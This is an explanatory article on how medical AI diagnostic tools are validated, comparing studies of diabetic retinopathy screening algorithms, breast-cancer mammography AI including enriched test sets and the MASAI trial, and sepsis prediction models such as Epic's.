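*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms on 311,604 photographs from 23,724 veterans. The veterans had attended screening in Seattle or Atlanta between 2006 and 2018, and the researchers kept every photograph regardless of quality. All the algorithms had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere. Five of the 23 invited companies completed the study, under an agreement that kept each algorithm's identity secret.

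The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the screening programme's original grades. These figures are not directly comparable with IDx-DR's because the veterans' programme refers people with any retinopathy, and mild disease is harder to detect. The companies knew this rule beforehand, but some of their products may still have been better suited to a higher referral threshold.

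Experts also regraded 735 visits, which let the team compare the algorithms with the programme's own graders. Only one algorithm matched the graders on both sensitivity and specificity. For moderate or worse disease, the graders missed no cases in gradable photographs, and three of the seven algorithms did about as well. One algorithm detected only 74% of proliferative cases, which is alarming for a product in clinical use.

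Pupil dilation had a large effect on how many visits graders could assess. Staff in Atlanta dilated every patient's pupils and staff in Seattle usually did not, and 2.5% of visits were ungradable in Atlanta, compared with 16.2% in Seattle. The algorithms' positive predictive values were also lower in Atlanta, at 25% to 39%, than in Seattle, at 42% to 63%. Graders recorded retinopathy at similar rates, 12.3% of visits in Atlanta and 13.7% in Seattle. Lee and colleagues suggest that the predictive values differed because retinopathy was less prevalent in Atlanta, at 15%, than in Seattle, at 30%, but those percentages include ungradable visits, which the study counted as needing referral. Most of the gap between the two percentages therefore comes from the difference in dilation.

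### Eight systems in the English screening programme

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues' *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), the largest comparison so far, names the products it tested. It included all consecutive screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022 (202,886 visits by 126,365 people) and analysed the 201,438 with complete grades. About 39% of the visits were by South Asian patients, 32% by White patients and 17% by Black patients. None of the systems had trained on these images.

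In the proposed use, unlike that of IDx-DR, software would read the photographs first and human graders would check only those it flagged. The reference standard was the screening programme's final human grade, after up to three graders had looked at the images. England refers patients to hospital for moderate or worse retinopathy, or for disease affecting the macula.

Human graders found 5,622 visits ungradable. The last column of the table, calculated by combining the study's published rates, shows how many of these visits each system flagged for a human to check.

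| System | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | Flagged without referable disease | Ungradable visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 84% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 96% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 77% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 56% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 65% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 51% |
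| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 36% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 56% |

All eight systems detected advanced disease well, and most of the cases they missed were mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the macula. Choosing between them mainly means trading off detection of those milder cases against graders' workload. England expects human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity for referable disease and 80% specificity, and only Remidio met both standards. The specificity standard matters less here because a false alarm goes to a human grader, not straight to hospital. Rudnicka and colleagues estimate that the systems could remove 26% to 77% of visits from the graders' queue.

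The ungradable visits are more worrying, because MONA would have cleared about 64% of them without anyone looking at the photographs. It may have read some correctly where a human could not, but there is no grade to check its results against. A screening service could protect these patients by also testing their vision. Flagging everyone with poor eyesight as well raised the lowest sensitivity among the eight systems from about 84% to 87%.

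The study was large enough to compare groups of patients, which a single trial with 198 diseased participants could not have done well. For moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups, and by up to seven points with age. Sensitivity to mild disease near the macula varied more, by up to 16 points between age groups. False-alarm rates varied most. Among patients without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 25% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of those aged 75 or over. It also flagged 54% of White patients and 38% of Black patients in this group, whereas EyeArt flagged 36% of White patients and 48% of Black patients.

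The results have two main weaknesses. First, 17 of the 25 invited companies chose not to take part, including Google and the maker of IDx-DR, so the eight that did may be better than the market as a whole. Second, only 10% of the visits that the first grader judged free of retinopathy went to a second grader, so if a system flagged disease that the first grader had missed, the study would usually have counted it as a false alarm.

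### Another country or another camera

EyeArt's sensitivity in a multicentre trial carried over to London, but its specificity did not. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% in the trial. In London, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 60%. Specificity was lower partly because the London study counted any retinopathy a system found as a positive result, and EyeArt flagged 84.5% of the patients whose mild disease did not need referral. It also flagged 26% of people with no visible retinopathy, and the London study may have used a different version of EyeArt. A service that based its staffing on the trial's specificity would have hired far too few graders.

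Screening programmes that store every photograph can test software on their own patients' images before buying it. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, used existing records from 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 primary-care clinics. This kind of study is much cheaper than a new trial, but it can't show how well the software would work with a camera the clinics have never used.

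A new camera may therefore need a new trial. The company behind IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, has adapted its system to a handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a preregistered study of this version at eight US primary-care practices in 2023. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of a rival product, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 people not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. Like the IDx-DR trial, these studies tested the products on previously undiagnosed patients in routine care.

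Health services elsewhere have adopted these programs or tested them on their own patients. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that Singapore uses a program called SELENA+ nationally, alongside human graders. In Scotland, a program tested on 11 years of past screening could have cut manual grading to about 44% of visits while detecting 96.6% of observable disease.

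Few studies have measured whether AI screening helps patients get treatment. A trial at 24 hospitals in Tanzania, described in LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), assigned half of 2,378 people to AI-supported screening and half to the standard pathway. Among those with retinopathy serious enough to refer, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. That is a large improvement, but almost two thirds of the patients in the AI group who needed referral did not see a specialist in that time. A sensitivity that counts every referred patient as a success, such as the 92% in the worked example, can therefore overstate how many people receive care.

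## Breast-cancer screening: test sets with added cancers

Breast-screening programmes regularly invite women in a set age range for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, whether or not they have symptoms. As in diabetic eye screening, the invitation list is a ready-made sampling frame. But in European programmes that screen every two years, typically only about 0.5% of the women screened have cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026). The IDx-DR trial analysed 819 people, 198 of whom had the eye disease. A breast-screening study would need almost 40,000 women to include 198 with cancer.

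Even 50 cancers give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If a tool flags 45 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. The other 9,950 women give a more precise estimate of specificity than most studies need. Stored mammograms are cheap to run through a program but expensive to have radiologists read, and researchers also have to find out what happened to each woman afterwards. They therefore often keep all the women with cancer and only some of the others, which is a form of enrichment.

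### Weighting the test set back to the screened population

Suppose researchers start with 10,000 screened women, 50 of whom have cancer. They put all 50 in the test set, along with a random 199 of the 9,950 others (1 in 50). The tool flags 45 of the women with cancer and 20 of the 199 without it.

In this test set, 45 of the 65 flagged women have cancer, a positive predictive value of 69%. But each woman without cancer stands for 50 women in the programme. To correct for this, researchers give each woman a weight equal to one divided by her chance of being selected, which is 1 for the women with cancer and 50 for the others:

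positive predictive value = (45 × 1) / (45 × 1 + 20 × 50) = 45 / 1,045 = 4.3%

| | Test set as counted | Weighted to 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 50 | 50 |
| Women without cancer | 199 | 9,950 |
| Cancers flagged | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms | 20 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 4.3% |

Reweighting doesn't change sensitivity, specificity or AUC, because all women with cancer get one weight and all women without it get another. But a tool calibrated on the unweighted test set would predict an average risk of 20% instead of 0.5%.

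The smaller test set makes the estimates less precise. With only 199 women without cancer, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 85% to 93%, so the predictive value could range from about 3% to 6%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

The correction works only because the researchers chose the 199 at random. Suppose 8,000 of the 9,950 women have clearly normal mammograms, and the tool flags 160 of them (2%). The other 1,950 have cysts, dense tissue or old scars that can resemble cancer, and the tool flags 840 of them. If the researchers pick all 199 controls from the clear normals, the tool will flag about four. Specificity will appear to be 98% instead of 90%, and weighting each false alarm by 50 will give a predictive value of 18%, four times the true figure. No choice of weights can fix this, because the sample contains none of the difficult cases.

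Real studies have used both kinds of enrichment. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies, eight of which had added cancers. Three of these included every woman with cancer and a random sample of those without. In one of the three, Swedish researchers had 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. They counted each woman without cancer 11 times, which lowered the share with cancer from 7.4% to 0.7%. Google's researchers needed two weights for the women without cancer in their US data because benign biopsies were over-represented. They gave each woman with a benign biopsy a weight of 0.64 and each woman who had not had a biopsy a weight of 23.61.

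Of the other five studies, one matched women with and without cancer on age and breast density. Researchers can correct for this matching if they know how many women of each age and density the programme screened. Two studies removed images with obvious signs of cancer, one chose cases partly by how difficult they looked, and one tested only mammograms on which radiologists had missed the cancer. Freeman and colleagues expect more distortion when researchers select by the appearance of the image or the cancer than when they include every woman with cancer and a random sample of the rest.

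*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) excluded studies that tested a program only on public benchmark collections, because these collections have no screening population and no follow-up to show which women were free of cancer.

### Cancers that nobody has found yet

Weighting also assumes that the researchers know who has cancer. Radiologists recall women with suspicious mammograms for more tests and, if necessary, a biopsy. The women they don't recall have no biopsy, like the skin patients whose moles doctors left in place. A missed cancer may cause a lump before the next screening (an interval cancer), show up at that screening, or never cause trouble. Here too, counting missed cancers takes years of follow-up, preferably through a cancer registry. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German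 screening detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, although two radiologists read every mammogram.

In a study of old mammograms, only the original radiologists' decisions determined who had a biopsy. If the radiologists and the AI both missed a cancer, and it wasn't found during follow-up, the study counts the woman as healthy and the AI as correct. If the AI flagged a cancer that the radiologists missed, the study may count the flag as a false alarm. Freeman and colleagues think the overall result is more likely to be an overestimate of sensitivity and an underestimate of specificity. In seven of the 12 studies they reviewed, follow-up of women with negative results lasted less than two years.

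Leaving out interval cancers can greatly raise a program's measured sensitivity. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that in Norway, a recent version of one program gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. If 70% of cancers were found at screening, as in Germany, and the highest score counted as a flag, the program's sensitivity would be 79%. A study without follow-up would miss the interval cancers and report 93.5%.

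However, not every interval cancer was detectable on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the other 69%. Some of those cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, and others may have grown later. Such cancers matter most in studies with long follow-up, such as *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023), which counted cancers from the first screening, the interval after it and the next screening two years later.

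Prospective studies can reduce the problem by investigating women whom only the AI flagged. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, radiologists discussed every mammogram that the AI scored above a set threshold, even if neither original reader had selected it. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, gave MRI scans to women whose mammograms radiologists had read as normal but whose AI scores were among the highest. Ciurescu and colleagues report that these scans found about four times as many cancers per 1,000 as scans given for dense breasts. Some of the AI's apparent false alarms were therefore real cancers. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, in results from December 2026, the women who had the MRI had less than a fifth of the rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure".

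### Small test sets and the DREAM challenge

The UK National Screening Committee commissioned Freeman's review to assess whether AI was ready for breast screening. The 12 studies it included covered 131,822 women, and none measured accuracy prospectively in a working screening programme. In the four studies that enrolled women consecutively or at random, between 0.64% and 1.1% of the women had cancer. In the other eight, the share ranged from 7.4% to 73.8%.

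In each of five small studies (1,086 women and 520 cancers in total), AI, alone or as an aid, was more accurate than a single radiologist reading the same test set in a laboratory. Three larger studies compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in practice for 79,910 women. In those studies, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists reaching a consensus.

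Most of the 36 systems were entries in one competition, so the result for 34 of them is weaker evidence against AI than it seems. The small studies also differed from the large ones in more than which women they included, because the radiologists in the small studies knew they were taking part in an experiment. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if small, selected test sets overstated AI's accuracy, and it was a good reason not to adopt the systems in 2021.

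That competition was the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, which began in 2016. According to its organiser, DREAM Challenges (2020), entrants sent in their algorithms and the organisers ran them on mammograms from a US health system and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, so entrants never received the images. This let many groups test their work on screening populations without anyone having to put the patients' records in a public repository.

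The Swedish data covered 68,008 consecutive women, 1.1% of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 12 months. The table compares specificities using figures from Freeman and colleagues. The organisers had set each algorithm's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity.

| Compared with | Sensitivity of both | Radiologists' specificity | Best algorithm's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 77.1% | 96.7% | 88.0% |
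| Consensus of radiologists | 83.9% | 98.5% | 81.2% |

For every 1,000 women without cancer, the best algorithm would have flagged 120, compared with 33 for the first radiologist. This difference amounts to almost 6,000 women in the whole group, too many for undiagnosed cancers to explain. Combining eight of the best algorithms raised specificity to 92.5%, still below the radiologist's.

Adding the first radiologist's assessment to the eight algorithms gave a specificity of 98.5%, higher than the radiologist's alone. Freeman and colleagues left this result out of their main analysis because it was calculated from old records, and radiologists might decide differently after seeing the AI's output. Ciurescu and colleagues report that the AUC in the challenge was 0.903 for the Swedish women and 0.858 for the US women, so results from even a complete screening population may not apply to another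 country's programme.

### Two reviews from 2026

More recent studies have used much larger and less selected groups. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million screening examinations. They excluded test sets in which more than 10% of the women had cancer, unless the researchers had reweighted the results. They rated the risk of bias from patient selection as high in two studies and unclear in one, while the other ten had included consecutive women. Detection with AI was almost the same as with conventional reading (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.07).

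The 10% limit did not remove all the enrichment. In one of the two high-risk studies, from Germany, radiologists found about 29 cancers per 1,000 examinations, roughly six times the usual number. Verification was also weak, because only seven of the 13 studies linked women with negative results to a cancer registry. Most of the 13 were simulations using past screening records. If such a simulation counts only the cancers that radiologists found, AI can match their detection but not exceed it, so a ratio close to 1 is not strong evidence that AI adds nothing. Sossavi and colleagues did not rate the certainty of the combined evidence.

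Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and found a high risk of bias from patient selection in ten, partly because they accepted more studies with added cancers. They also marked down before-and-after comparisons and a large German study in which radiologists chose whether to use AI. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for the accuracy of AI used alone and moderate for MASAI, a randomised trial.

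In their most surprising result, the average AUC was nearly the same in five enriched studies (0.891) and nine studies of consecutive women (0.889). The averages should match if researchers include all the cancers and sample the other women at random. They could also match if some researchers picked easy cases and others picked hard ones, so that the errors cancelled out. Because there were only five enriched studies, which tested different programs in different countries, the interval for their average is wide (0.831 to 0.932), and a substantial effect of enrichment could have gone undetected.

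The similar averages are also a poor guide to how a program would perform in a particular clinic. Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that the AUC in a new screening programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. They describe a UK regional service where using the manufacturer's threshold would have meant recalling 48.3% of women. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. A service can detect this kind of problem by running the program on its own consecutive mammograms, without waiting for cancers to appear.

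### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers running the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women attending routine screening to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the program Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

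Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The table also includes detection rates from Ciurescu's review, and group sizes and interval-cancer counts from ecancer, a cancer news site.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
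|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase interval cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of less than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its goal. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although the university's announcement is headed "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions.

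The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The researchers assigned women at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. The standard group therefore probably still had several dozen undiagnosed cancers after two years. If it had as many in total as the AI group, standard reading found about 62% of them, rather than the reported 73.8%. Some of the undiagnosed cancers will appear at later screenings, but others might never have harmed the women, in which case finding similar cancers in the AI group led to unnecessary treatment. Researchers can't distinguish between these cancers with two years of follow-up, even in a large randomised trial.

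MASAI is nevertheless much stronger evidence than the earlier test sets, because the women were ordinary screening participants and the radiologists were making real decisions. Specificity did not fall. The main limitation is that the trial tested one program in one country. Such a trial also needs many women. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the difference in cancers found was still not statistically significant after the first 80,033.

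Larger trials are under way. England has begun recruiting for EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and run for three years. Ciurescu and colleagues also list randomised trials of 150,000 women in Norway and 400,000 in the United States.

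### Where added cancers are the better choice

Enriched test sets let researchers compare readers using far fewer mammograms. PERFORMS, a quality-assurance scheme for NHS breast screening, gives readers sets of mammograms with known results. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used 1,200 of these mammograms to compare a commercial program with 1,258 human readers. At the natural cancer rate, each reader would have to read 10,000 mammograms to see 50 cancers, for a total of more than 12 million readings.

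Enrichment is also often the only practical way to study a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the women screened and has the usual cancer rate, a programme must screen 500,000 women to find 50 cancers in that group. Researchers can get an answer much sooner by collecting all the group's cancers from several years of records, along with a random sample of the group's women without cancer. Much of this work remains to be done. Only seven of the 26 studies in Ciurescu's review reported accuracy by breast density, although dense tissue can hide tumours.

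The main objection is that a radiologist who expects half the women to have cancer may read mammograms differently from one who expects one in 200, whereas a program gives a mammogram the same score whatever else is in the set. Radiologists may also read differently in a laboratory because their mistakes there don't affect patients. Freeman and colleagues cite a 2008 study of this "laboratory effect". Their review also includes a US test set in which 46% of the women had cancer and five radiologists had an average specificity of 66.9%, compared with the usual figure of about 89% in US screening. The choice of controls may explain part of that gap. Weighting can't correct the rest, because it changes how much each woman counts, not how the radiologist read her mammogram.

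Having the same radiologists read with and without AI, under the same conditions, removes some of this bias, but it may not show how they would respond to the AI in practice. In the worked example, 69% of the women the tool flags in the test set have cancer, compared with 4% in the clinic. Radiologists who learn to trust its flags in the laboratory could therefore recall too many women in a real programme. There is also a risk that radiologists who get used to false alarms in the clinic start to ignore correct flags.

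## Sepsis warnings: intensive-care databases, vendor data and local testing

A sepsis warning program may score the same hospital patient every 15 minutes for days, whereas a mammography program scores each examination once. Researchers who test a sepsis program therefore have to choose moments as well as patients, and they can choose the wrong moments even with hundreds of thousands of real hospital records.

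Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 1.7 million people develop sepsis each year in the United States and 270,000 die. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many other illnesses. A warning helps most if it arrives before clinicians recognise the sepsis themselves. The target population for a warning tool is therefore every moment in a patient's stay, on the wards where the tool will run, when nobody has yet begun treating sepsis.

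### How the definition, the ward and the moment change the result

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from Epic Systems, a large US vendor of electronic health records, on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. It compared three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, common in research, requires organ dysfunction around the time a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. SEP-1, which hospitals use for government quality reports, requires organ dysfunction and signs of inflammation. The Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public-health surveillance, requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

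| Definition and group | AUC |
|---|---|
| SEP-1, all visits (1.2% had sepsis) | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3, all visits (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, all visits (2.0%) | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3, only patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 |
| Sepsis-3 within 8 hours, scores from the emergency department | 0.90 |
| Sepsis-3 within 8 hours, scores from ordinary wards | 0.82 |
| Sepsis-3 within 8 hours, scores from intensive care | 0.76 |

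Case mix explains the fall from 0.89 to 0.75. In 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Only about 0.3% of these patients had sepsis, and including them adds many easy comparisons between patients with and without sepsis. The 0.75 is the more relevant figure for a hospital that wants warnings about the patients it admits.

Detecting sepsis in intensive care is hard for the same reason. Most patients there already have abnormal vital signs and failing organs, whether or not they have sepsis. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026) compared 61 measurements in septic and non-septic patients at a hospital in Mallorca. In the emergency department 58 of the 61 differed significantly, but in intensive care only 23 did. Some of that gap may reflect smaller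 numbers of patients, which make differences less likely to reach significance. But the team's own model also performed worse in critical care, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.975 in the emergency department.

Which moments are evaluated can matter even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays near Boston in two ways. First they kept one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. Then, for each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was 4%, or 24 false alerts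 for every true one.

The first method selects scores with hindsight, because nobody on the ward knows which eight hours will precede sepsis. The second is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it is a harsh test. Dutta's team got an AUC of 0.84 for individual scores with the same eight-hour horizon, perhaps partly because they pooled scores from all times. Tuttle's team calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Sepsis is most common soon after arrival, so a model can get a good pooled AUC by giving new arrivals higher scores than patients on their fifth day. Unlike Tuttle's hospitals, Dutta's had also retrained the model on their own patients.

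### MIMIC and the PhysioNet challenge

Academic researchers mostly build sepsis models from public intensive-care records, above all MIMIC, a database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a 2025 review, found that 344 of 572 studies used MIMIC. Only 84 of the 572 had tested a model on external data, and 67 of those 84 used MIMIC to build or test the model. The external test data are therefore often a second convenience sample. Prospective evaluation is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a June 2026 review, covers 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 27 had external validation and three had a prospective evaluation.

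PhysioNet distributes MIMIC and helps run an annual competition. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* notes that the 2012 competition's data came entirely from an early version of MIMIC. For the 2019 competition, Reyna's team collected intensive-care records from three US hospital systems. They published the records of 40,336 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess and Emory University Hospital, and withheld those of 24,819 others, including all patients from a third system, which they did not name. Teams submitted code, and the organisers ran it once on the full hidden set.

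Each program had to decide every hour whether to predict sepsis. The organisers' utility score rewarded correct alerts from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after, with the largest reward at 6 hours before. It penalised missed sepsis and, more lightly, false alarms. A perfect program would score 1, and one that never raised an alert would score 0.

The organisers could score entries from 88 teams. These entries generally did much better at the two hospitals with public data than at the third. The table shows how well teams' ranks at one hospital predicted their ranks at another, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

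| Hospitals compared | Rank correlation, AUC | Rank correlation, utility |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess and Emory | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess and hidden hospital | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| Emory and hidden hospital | 0.95 | 0.01 |

A team's utility rank at either public hospital did not predict its rank at the hidden one, but the order by AUC hardly changed. The likely reason is that utility depends on an alert threshold and AUC does not. A program could still put the hidden hospital's patients in a reasonable order of risk, but a threshold that suited Boston and Atlanta produced too many or too few alerts there. A developer who reported only AUC would have missed this problem, which the skin-cancer program ADAE also had in MIDAS.

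The competition also left out many of the patients who most need a warning. The organisers excluded anyone whose sepsis began less than four hours after admission to intensive care, and had no records from ordinary wards or the emergency department. In Tuttle's hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours of the hospital stay.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Vendors have access to far more hospitals than academic researchers do. Epic built the first version of its sepsis model, a form of logistic regression, on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, *All models are local*, 2023). Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

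In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the sepsis model on all 38,455 eligible adult hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system over ten months. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so the positive predictive value was 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Clinicians had promptly given antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases it identified. The hospital would have had to investigate about 38 flagged patients for each of those 183.

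Epic's developers and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so they sampled different moments in patients' care. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

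Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients. The objection to the threshold is reasonable with regard to the number of alerts, but a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases already missed, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

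The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, so its poor results at Michigan were not simply due to an unlucky choice of hospital.

### Predictions made before treatment

Doctors often start treating sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria. A model given their orders can then predict sepsis from a doctor's existing suspicion, much as an X-ray program can detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input.

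*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The researchers took the model's highest score from each of three periods. The last period ended at the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps to show whether organs are getting enough oxygen.

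| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The patients and the model are the same in every row. In the last row, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than a patient picked at random.

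An AUC below 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the model ranked patients backwards, because patients without sepsis probably had their whole stay to reach a high score, while those with sepsis had only the hours before treatment. The treatment orders do not explain the entire decline. Kamran's team built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Any model has less information to use early in a stay.

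According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. A real fall in deaths would matter more than any AUC, but the study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. The odds may therefore have fallen because staff who had become more alert to sepsis recorded more mild cases.

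### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and lets each health system retrain it on local patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained the model and begun using it. At each system, they found the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity.

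| Health system | Median stay, days | AUC | Threshold | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.9 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 1.25 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.2 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.2 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new model performed better than the original, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

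The differences between hospitals remain large even though all four had retrained the model. Wong's team suggests that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins outside the hospital than inside it. The mix of patients without sepsis probably contributes too. The two systems with the highest AUCs had a median stay of about five hours, so most of their patients must have made brief visits to the emergency department.

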